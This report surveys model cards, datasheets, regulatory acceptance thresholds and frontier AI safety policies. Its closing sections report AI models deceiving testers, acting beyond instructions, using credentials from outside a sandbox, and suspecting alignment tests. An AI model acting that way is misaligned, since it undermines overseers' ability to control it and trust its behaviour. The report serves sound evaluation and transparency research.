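The guideline has lost much of its force at the federal level. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against private employers, then gave its staff until the end of September to close pending charges based only on such effects. The order did not itself repeal the guideline, and it could not change the Civil Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1991 to include this form of discrimination. Rejected applicants can still sue, and a ratio of 0.72 would help their case.

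Compliance with the New York law seems to have been poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. An employer with a bad ratio therefore has a motive not to publish it and can plausibly claim that the law doesn't apply.

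The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, perhaps because applicants can't easily tell that software rejected them. Local Law 144 sets no limit on the ratio, and most employers in the study hadn't published one.

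### Medical devices

Medical regulators have long decided in advance what result a test must reach. A well-known AI system in this category is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. It was designed for primary care offices, where no eye specialist would check its results.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, they set goals of at least 85% sensitivity, meaning a false negative rate of at most 15%, and at least 82.5% specificity, meaning a false positive rate of at most 17.5%. Among the 819 patients whose results they could analyse, the system found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. After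 correcting for having recruited extra high-risk patients, they reported 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, several months before Mitchell and colleagues posted their proposal for model cards.

Because the goals were set in advance, readers can see that the system met them and by how much. The margin was fairly small. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could still be below the 85% goal.

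The 85% figure applied only to this trial. When the FDA created a legal category for retinal diagnostic software, it required manufacturers to test sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values, but set no minimums in the regulation. A later competitor has to persuade the agency that its results are good enough for its product's intended use.

For a few devices, the FDA has written numerical limits into the regulation itself. Integrated continuous glucose monitors are sensors worn on the body that can send readings to an insulin pump. More than 85% of readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre, which is dangerously low, must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a laboratory-grade blood measurement. Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood value. The lower end of a confidence interval has to meet these limits, so a lucky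 result in a small study would not be enough. IDx-DR's sensitivity would have failed an 85% limit applied in this way.

Such a rule is easier to write for a glucose monitor than for a general classifier. Every monitor measures the same substance and can be compared with a trusted method, and doctors broadly agree on which errors could lead a pump to give a harmful dose of insulin. The developer of the crack detector couldn't know whether its customers made bicycle frames or garden chairs, so it couldn't know how harmful a missed crack would be.

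For most AI devices, the FDA now asks manufacturers for evidence tailored to the device. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that they report performance with confidence intervals, break it down by relevant patient groups, and explain how they will monitor the device after release. The draft includes an example model card as one way to give users this information. The card supplements the agency's review.

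Under the FDA's guidance on updates, a manufacturer that expects to retrain its model can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and the acceptance criteria the new version must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release an update that meets the criteria without a new application. The plan doesn't cover an update that fails the criteria, even if the manufacturer documents the result thoroughly.

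## How much performance information do published documents contain?

Most readers of model cards see only the results the developer chose to publish, whereas a regulator can refuse to approve a device until the manufacturer supplies the results it asked for. Since 2022, researchers have checked the contents of published cards several times, mainly on Hugging Face. They found some kind of performance information in anywhere from 7% to over 90% of cards. Most of this difference probably comes from which cards they examined and what they looked for.

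### Model cards in 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the Hub as of 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, or about 43%. (The paper prints 44.2%, which doesn't match its counts.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so someone choosing a popular model would usually have found a card.

A program then searched each card for keywords that suggest a particular section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

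| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in cards' evaluation sections by topic and found performance results in only 26.9% of the sections. Multiplying this by the share of cards with an evaluation section gives about 4% of all cards, or fewer than 2% of all models on the Hub. The true figure is probably higher, because this method would miss results in a table with no sentence around it or under a heading without the right keyword. The reported results tended to be averages over a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to break such averages down.

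Only the sections on training and environmental impact became more common over time, while those on evaluation and limitations became rarer. Model-building tools had automatically written about 85% of the environmental impact sections. This suggests that one way to get more numbers into cards is to have software record them.

A smaller study from the same year gives an even lower figure. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that 39.6% of the 55,280 models on the Hub on 4 July 2022 had non-empty cards. They read a random sample of 378 cards and matched the headings to the sections Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Only 26 of the cards (6.9%) had a metrics section.

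The sample's margin of error is less than three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between 6.9% and 15.4%. The two teams counted different things. The larger study would count a section that described only the test data as evaluation, but Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had a separate category for evaluation data.

The study also found that about 52% of the cards had a heading for intended use, but 31% of the cards had nothing under that heading.

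### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a card. The share had risen from 43%, but the Hub had grown about 25-fold, so the number of models without a card rose from about 43,000 to more than 600,000.

The median card had 238 words, which is enough for a description, a few scores and a warning, but not for much explanation of how the developer obtained the scores. A few very long cards, including one of about 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436.

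Many models on the Hub are adaptations of other models. Laufer and colleagues found that cards tend to become shorter as developers adapt one model from another, and that templates and automatically generated text become more common. Further training can change a model's error rates, so if the adapted model's card has no results, a reader who turns to the original model's card may find figures that no longer apply.

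The most popular open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, almost always have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026 and found that 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

The team also searched for keywords from a NIST list of risks. They found terms related to information security for 288 models, to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and to harmful bias for 183. A keyword shows only that the developer mentioned a subject, which they may not have tested for. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not explain how the developer had tested the model or when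 its safeguards failed.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports the most favourable figure. It graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 categories, marking each category as detailed, mentioned only or absent. Over 90% of the cards included evaluation metrics, often in detail. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias and fairness, but many of these did so superficially.

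### Why the counts differ

Some studies give percentages of all models and others give percentages of cards, which can make similar findings seem contradictory. For example, *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets, while the 2022 finding was that 74.3% of cards had a training section. Only about a third of those sections described the data, and more than half of the models had no card. About 10% of all models in 2022 therefore had a card that described their training data, which is close to 14%.

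How much performance information a study finds also depends on how it searches. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 52 for evaluation. A person reading the cards would recognise most of these, but a keyword search could easily miss some.

An extreme example is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The study reports that the fields for metrics and intended use were empty for every model, even though Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found a heading for intended use in half of their cards. The empty fields therefore probably reflect what the extraction software could recognise, and they aren't evidence that every card lacks metrics. Still, a buyer who relied on such software to screen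 models would have had no performance figures.

More popular models also tend to be better documented. In 2022, evaluation sections were three times as common among the top 100 models as among all models with cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher for documentation quality than the bottom 1,000.

Chae and colleagues, however, found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The findings are compatible, because all 500 models they studied were among the most popular of the roughly two million on the Hub. A popular model is more likely than an obscure one to have a thorough card, but within the top 500, the developer's identity is a better guide to how thorough the card is. Meta and Google tended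 to use more of the safety keywords than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

Some of the rise since 2022 may be a real improvement, but it is hard to say how much because the later studies didn't use the same method as the 2022 count. The 100 cards in the *AI Transparency Atlas* covered many types and sizes of model, but they may not resemble the 1.2 million cards on the Hub, half of which have 238 words or fewer.

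### The largest developers

Hugging Face counts provide little information about companies that offer their models only through their own products. The best-known measure of these companies' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

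The points are for disclosure, so a company that published terrible test results would earn as many as one that published excellent results.

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Measured effect of its safeguards | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
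| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than about risks because good capability scores help sell a model, whereas results on risks could expose the company to lawsuits. The risk thresholds in the table are levels of danger at which a company would withhold a model or test it further. Like the capability thresholds in California's SB 53, they don't cover ordinary mistakes.

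The last row of the table affects how a reader should interpret all the capability scores. If some test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will be higher than it would be on new questions. A buyer who required 80% on a test couldn't tell whether a model that scored 85% got the extra five points from memorised answers.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, states that the team deliberately made several indicators harder to satisfy. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition also submitted reports about themselves, often with new information, whereas only seven of the 13 did so in 2025. Some of the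 decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company's score also depends heavily on who designs the scale. xAI was joint last in the index but among the leaders in Mamirov and colleagues' *AI Transparency Atlas*, with about 80%. The Atlas gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and used three language models to grade the results of a web search. xAI satisfied at most three of the index's 34 indicators on training data, computing power and other resources. The Atlas is also more recent and reviewed documents for Grok 4.1, while the index covered Grok 3. Neither total measures how many error rates a company publishes, so a buyer interested in them should look at the individual indicators.

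### Dataset cards

Hugging Face also hosts dataset cards, which cover some of the same subjects as a datasheet in less detail. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 58.2% of the 24,065 datasets on the site had a card on 16 March 2023. Nearly half of those cards were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had a card with any documentation. In July 2022, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found a similar share, 28.5% of 6,758 datasets.

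As with models, popular datasets were much better documented. The 30.9% of datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95% of downloads. Of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded datasets, 86% had content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

Even in the top 100 dataset cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%. The numbers in a dataset card are therefore more likely to be counts of items than measurements of their quality. Yang and colleagues quote, as typical of the limitations section, a statement that "a number of errors, omissions and inconsistencies are expected". This is as vague as the "small number" of errors in the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild.

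The labels are especially hard to judge. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled 321 Hugging Face dataset cards and found that only 12% had information about the people who labelled the data. Other repositories have gaps too. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked 100 popular datasets from four repositories and found that information on how the creators had collected and processed the data was especially scarce.

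### Averages without groups

A published score may still be too vague to compare with a limit. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, showed this by trying to summarise the published evaluations of three language models on a one-page form. Their form has fields for:

- the types of input and output tested, such as text or images
- the languages tested
- each capability, with the benchmark, the metric, the score and how the tester prompted the model
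- safety results, in the same format
- risk assessments by outsiders, with a link to the report
- notes from the developer.

They searched technical reports, model cards, blog posts and code repositories, and marked whatever they couldn't find as unavailable.

| | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gemini Flash 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores found | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Scores with a known metric | 9 | 5 | 0 |
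| Safety results | One average | None found | None found |
| Outside risk assessment | None found | None found | None found |

Three models, all from 2024 or early 2025, illustrate the difficulties, though they are too few to represent the field. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the best documentation of the three. The documentation gave only one safety result, an average of 80.6 across six datasets. Five scores of 95 and one below 9 would produce the same average, so a company that wanted at least 70 on every kind of safety test couldn't tell whether the model passed.

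Readers can misinterpret a score if the document doesn't name the metric. For example, Gemini scored 39.2 on CoVoST2, a speech translation test. Translation scores often measure similarity to a human translation, and 39.2 could be a good result on such a scale. A reader who isn't told the metric might instead take 39.2 for the percentage of sentences that the model translated correctly.

Readers also need to know when a score is likely to get worse. For *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) studied five model cards that earlier researchers had praised and five for models that were popular at the time. All ten explained the data, the process or the results of training and evaluation. However, they found little explanation of what affects a model's accuracy, even though the original model card has a section on such factors.

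### Missing test conditions

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from EvalCards, contains the largest study of reported scores. It combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, test software and other public sources. The data overrepresent frontier models and English-language benchmarks.

Their system first establishes exactly what each score measures. Someone may report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", for example, when the figure is its accuracy on one part of a particular version called MATH-500. The system then gives readers four kinds of information:

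- reproducibility, meaning whether the report includes the basic settings needed to run the test again
- completeness, meaning how many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have been filled in
- provenance, meaning whether the developer or someone else reported the score
- comparability, meaning whether scores from different sources or test conditions disagree.

At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Most tests have only two such settings: the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. A low maximum can reduce a score by cutting the model off before it finishes. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, testers should also report their plan and limits, such as how many steps the agent may take. Nobody had done so for any result in the collection.

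In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers reported none of the basic settings and the outsiders reported about 17% of them. The benchmarks were also thinly documented, with a median of 10.7% of the 28 fields completed.

Reuel and colleagues' system shows readers what is missing and lets them decide how much it matters. By design, it does not grade developers or set a pass mark.

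### Repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a careful tester runs a test several times. Qwen's score of 25.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, must be an average of several runs, because 25% of 30 is seven and a half. But the form that Dhar and colleagues designed has no field for the number of runs or a confidence interval, so a developer could report these only in the notes.

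If the developer had run the test once and the model had answered 8 of the 30 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 14% to 44%. A buyer who required at least 20% couldn't be confident that the model met the requirement. Further runs would reduce the uncertainty due to the model's randomness, but not the uncertainty due to having only 30 questions.

The basic settings that Reuel and colleagues look for don't include the random seed, a number that lets a tester reproduce the same random choices. Even the 3.5% of results reported with all the basic settings may therefore differ somewhat when the test is rerun.

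### Independent checks

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card depends on its writer's integrity. Independent testing would reduce that dependence, but few models have been given the same test by two parties. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations had scores reported by only one party.

The 98.2% figure means that readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. It doesn't mean that developers reported 98.2% of the results themselves, because the party reporting a score was often an outsider, such as a university that runs a leaderboard. Results that came only from the developer were most common for agent tests (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

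In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. The organisations may have used different settings, which they mostly didn't report, and Reuel and colleagues didn't account for chance, so the differences aren't necessarily a sign of dishonesty. Still, a buyer has reason to hesitate before relying on a model that passes a threshold by two points according to a single source.

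### How often could a reader apply an acceptance threshold?

How easily a reader can apply a performance threshold depends on what the threshold covers. A minimum average score on a well-known benchmark would be the easiest to apply. Readers will usually find some scores for a popular model or one from a large company, though not always for the right benchmark. For a model picked at random from the Hub, the chance of finding any result was probably a few per cent in 2022. It is likely to be higher now, but it can't have been above 67% in 2025 for a reader who relied on the model's own card, because the other 33% of models had no card.

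The importance of missing test settings also depends on how far the reported score is above the buyer's requirement. If a buyer requires 80%, the missing settings probably won't change the decision when the developer reports 95%, but they might when it reports 82%. The buyer could rerun the test under known conditions for only about one result in 28.

A limit on a specific kind of error is much harder to apply. To check a spam filter against its 1% limit on wrongly flagged email, the law firm from the earlier example needs the false positive rate, the decision threshold at which the developer measured it, and some assurance that the test emails resembled its own. If it also wants to protect clients who write in Spanish, it needs the rate for Spanish emails, measured on enough of them to be reliable. No one appears to have published a count of the cards that contain all of this. The share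 is probably very small, because most of the results in the 2022 cards were averages and Hugging Face's template has no prompt for the decision threshold. The firm would usually have to test the filter on its own email or require the vendor to supply the figures before signing a contract.

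## Does writing the document change what developers build or release?

Even a model card that discloses little could be useful if writing it led developers to fix the model. Gebru and colleagues hoped that answering a datasheet's questions would lead dataset creators to reflect on possible harms and perhaps change their plans. The relevant experiments are small and mostly record what developers noticed or wrote down. OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, has held back a model because of its test results, but it did so under an internal standard and before it would normally have published a document about the model.

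### An experiment with a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers and data scientists the same fictional assignment. The client, a chain of jewellery shops, wanted software to find faces in its security footage, recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. Each participant had about 25 minutes to look at 171 photographs sampled from the proposed training data and plan what to do, while thinking aloud.

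Boyd had planted several problems. About 89% of the photographs appeared to show white people and 71% appeared to show men. The people in them had not necessarily agreed to this use, and the shops might punish innocent customers.

Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet, which disclosed that the data came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that consent was uncertain. Ten of them opened it without encouragement. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with 4 of the 12 without a datasheet. If the datasheet had no effect, a random split of these 23 people would still produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an effect.

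The gap also disappeared by the end of the session. Boyd interviewed the participants afterwards, first about their plans in general and then directly about ethical or legal problems. By the end of the interviews, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one problem, as had 10 of the 11 people with a datasheet. The remaining person had never opened it. Most of the engineers without a datasheet could evidently see a problem but had not brought it up. Boyd points out that simply asking engineers about ethical problems may help a great deal.

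The datasheet seemed to influence one engineer's thinking. The engineer skimmed several answers, remarking that they didn't matter for this job, then read that no one had analysed the data's impact on the people in it. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said, and later considered looking for another dataset.

Four participants in Boyd's experiment considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. This is the closest the experiment came to showing a change in what someone would build, and chance would put all four in that group only about 4% of the time. But Boyd recorded many kinds of response, and some were more common among participants without a datasheet. Four people without a datasheet wanted a human to check the system's decisions, compared with two with a datasheet. The only participant who considered stopping the project had no datasheet.

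The participants also only described plans, and an engineer with a deadline and a paying client might keep a dataset that they would reject in an exercise. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when participants in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

Many participants wanted to rebalance the photographs, but they disagreed about the target. Some wanted the mix of people to match the shops' customers, while others wanted it to match the US population or to have equal numbers from each group. One wanted it to match the population of criminals, and two wanted a mix that would make the model about equally accurate for everyone. The datasheet showed that the data was unbalanced but did not specify how much imbalance was acceptable.

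Boyd wrote the datasheet, so the experiment shows how developers respond to someone else's document while planning a model. It doesn't test whether writing a datasheet changes the writer's plans.

### Writing a card during development

Bhat and colleagues came closer to testing that. They built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples, and points out empty sections when the user exports the card.

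Sixteen data scientists received a notebook and an incomplete model card, and half also had DocML. They spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks. In one, they chose between two models and completed the card. In the other, they developed a new model using different features of the data and updated the card.

Three of the eight DocML users added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity. Nobody in the other group did, although Bhat and colleagues had told everyone about model cards beforehand. A prompt next to the code may therefore work better than just knowing about model cards. But even if DocML made no difference, all three would be in the same group by chance about one time in five. One of the three could also use DocML only at the end of the second task because of a technical fault.

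DocML did not help people correct mistakes. Bhat and colleagues planted three mismatches between the card and the notebook, for example in the model's settings. The DocML users fixed 9 out of a possible 24, and the others fixed 10. The session was short, so the DocML users may have had less time to check the old sections because they spent time on new ones.

Bhat and colleagues compared the two groups' documents, not their models. It is important to record that a model uses race, but they don't report whether doing so led anyone to remove race from a model or choose a different one.

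Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, found that developers may notice a problem without writing it down. They asked eight developers, all with graduate training in computer science, to imagine designing a system that scores either loan or university applicants. The developers filled in a model card while thinking aloud, and the researchers compared what the developers said with what they wrote.

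The developers mentioned undesirable consequences 14 times aloud but only twice in writing. They also talked about the people their system would affect and about their own choices that they considered unethical, but the researchers found neither topic on their cards.

One developer of a loan system joked about being "a little unethical" and asking for applicants' addresses. The finished card mentioned that the model might rely on a misleading link between address and income, but did not describe this as an ethical problem. Another developer said they had removed applicants' age because using it wasn't fair, but their card still listed age as a variable. If this had been a real project, the card would have shown readers a problem that the transcript suggested was solved.

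All eight said afterwards that they had left out nothing relevant. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the eight may have thought the card was the wrong place for such remarks, or that people are reluctant to put their views on sensitive matters in writing. If reluctance is the reason, it would probably be stronger at a company that publishes its cards after lawyers review them.

The developers were more willing to write down restrictions on other people. In several cards, they stated that the model should not make the final decision about an applicant. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, found a similar emphasis in 265 published documents, which mostly covered risks and restrictions on use, usually briefly, and gave little concrete advice on reducing the risks. Many projects had identical passages about ethics. A developer who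 copies such a passage may not have thought about their own model.

It is unclear how much of the developers' reflection in the interviews came from the model card, because Nunes and colleagues had also given them a summary of ethical principles from medicine and had no comparison group without a card. The systems were imaginary, so the developers had no actual model to change or release to stop.

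### The toxicity classifier's improvement

The sample card for Perspective API describes a real product whose bias shrank between versions 1 and 5. The card can't have caused that improvement, because Mitchell and colleagues wrote it after both versions existed.

The comparison does show that the test was useful, since the same template sentences revealed a fault in one version and confirmed that it was much smaller in a later one. Dixon and colleagues had also found that they could reduce the bias by adding harmless Wikipedia text containing the affected identity terms to the training data. In this case a team found the problem, repaired the model and tested it again, and the card made the results easier for outsiders to find.

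A card could still influence a later version. Once a company has published results for "gay" and "lesbian", readers will notice if those results get worse or disappear from the next card. This is a plausible benefit of regular publication, but one card comparing two past versions can't demonstrate it.

### Cards written by language models

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted creators to think about their assumptions while answering the questions. In 2026, the most obvious way to fill the empty cards on Hugging Face is to have a language model write them, and researchers have begun to measure how well this works.

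Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, generated cards for 48 models from files such as the accompanying research paper and the model's configuration. Of these cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the rest typically had an error in one section. Sections that required judgement, such as Caveats and Recommendations, were the least similar to those in the models' human-written cards.

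These conditions were favourable because Toma and colleagues had started with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only those with long, detailed cards. The research paper was by far the most useful source, and many models without a card probably have no paper either.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten language models could write documentation from 2,541 papers about models and datasets. On average, the systems filled in more than 70% of the expected information on topics such as model details and performance metrics, but less than half on ethical considerations and maintenance. Even the best system left out 21% of the fields on its model cards. Giving it the project's code repository and Hugging Face page as well as the paper made almost no difference.

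A language model can copy out the licence, architecture and test scores for a developer, and it can also tidy up existing cards. In a separate test, Toma and colleagues had a language model rearrange the 48 human-written cards into a standard order, and it typically lost only 4.5% of the information. A standard order would help people compare models.

Software that generates model cards can only report what someone has already recorded. If a team never tested its spam filter on Spanish email, a generated card may state that the results are unavailable, omit the subject, or include plausible but invented results. If the team hasn't decided how many errors would be too many, there is no limit for the software to report. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts that need human review.

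The objection to automation is therefore strongest for the sections that were supposed to make developers think, which are also the ones that language models write worst. A developer who carefully checks a generated draft might still notice a missing test, but none of these studies measured whether developers do, or whether most would just approve the draft.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

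Frontier AI companies normally write two documents. A safety policy specifies in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards or a halt, and a system card reports a particular model's test results. Model cards set no acceptance threshold, and the safety policy is the closest equivalent, though it covers only the most serious risks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The company tests a model for these abilities, an internal safety group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release it. They may release a model with High capability only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For biology, these might include blocking dangerous requests and monitoring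 accounts. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promised to halt its development until it had specified adequate ones.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. Google sets an "alert threshold" in its tests, somewhat below the level it considers critical, so that it has time to respond. If a model reaches the critical level, the developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body inside Google must accept the argument before general release.

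Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained the firmest commitment to halt. If a model crossed a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause deployment or training. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally whenever safeguards fell short, and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

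Most of these companies' thresholds have been verbal, and the exceptions mainly measure the speed of research or the cost of an attack.

| Policy | A threshold in words | A threshold with a number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon | Speeds up AI research so that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
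| Anthropic, May 2025 | Gives people with basic technical training significant help in making such weapons | Speeds up AI progress so that one year brings as much as two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Gives a poorly resourced group significant help towards causing mass casualties | Makes a high-impact cyberattack at least ten times cheaper |

Google removed its factor of ten in September 2025 and described the amount of harm in words instead. Even a number in the policy is harder to check than the law firm's 1% limit on wrongly flagged email, because the firm can count its emails, but nobody can directly measure how much cheaper a model would make a cyberattack. Testers use practice exercises, and someone has to judge what the scores imply about a real attack.

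A policy without a measurable limit can still change a release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards and security measures to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and other weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The policy contributed to the decision because it specified what to do when test results were inconclusive. Anthropic then reported the decision in the system card.

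Companies also have a legal reason to follow these policies, now that California can seek penalties under SB 53 from a large developer that breaks its own policy. But a model that stays below every capability threshold can still deceive its users.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters attributed the decision to the model's results in internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet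 the Bar'*).

Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. A model that doesn't need supervision at each step is more useful, but the lack of supervision means it can also do more damage when it exceeds its instructions.

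This decision differed from those in the table of capability thresholds because Jain's explanation was about how the model behaved, not whether it could help someone build a weapon. "The bar" was in effect an acceptance threshold for deception and unauthorised actions, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it. Outsiders don't know how often the model deceived the testers, how often would have been acceptable, or whether OpenAI set the limit before seeing the results.

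OpenAI would presumably have released the model on schedule if it had not run the tests. It also needed some standard, written or not, to judge the results against; otherwise it would only have reported them. The system card contributed least to the decision, because OpenAI normally publishes one when it releases a model, and it cancelled this model before that point.

The prospect of publication may still have mattered. If OpenAI had gone ahead, it would have had to either report high levels of deception in the system card or leave them out and risk discovery. The decision may also have been easier because OpenAI already had new products to sell. Gangwar notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

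In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month. Customers might reasonably assume that it passed the test its predecessor failed, but without a published limit, they can't check how far it was from the limit or whether the limit stayed the same.

### A published rate without a limit

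Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, would stay inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

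The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, and giving the rate is far more informative than saying the model "may occasionally exceed its permissions". But improvement over an older model doesn't establish that the new one is good enough. A bank that accepts such behaviour in at most 1% of similar cases should reject Mythos 5.2, while a company with a 5% limit could accept it. Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but it didn't state a rate on this test that would have changed this rating.

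The 3.1% rate may not hold in ordinary use. The real rate could be lower because Anthropic had made the sandbox easy to leave, or higher if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the institute's own tests (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

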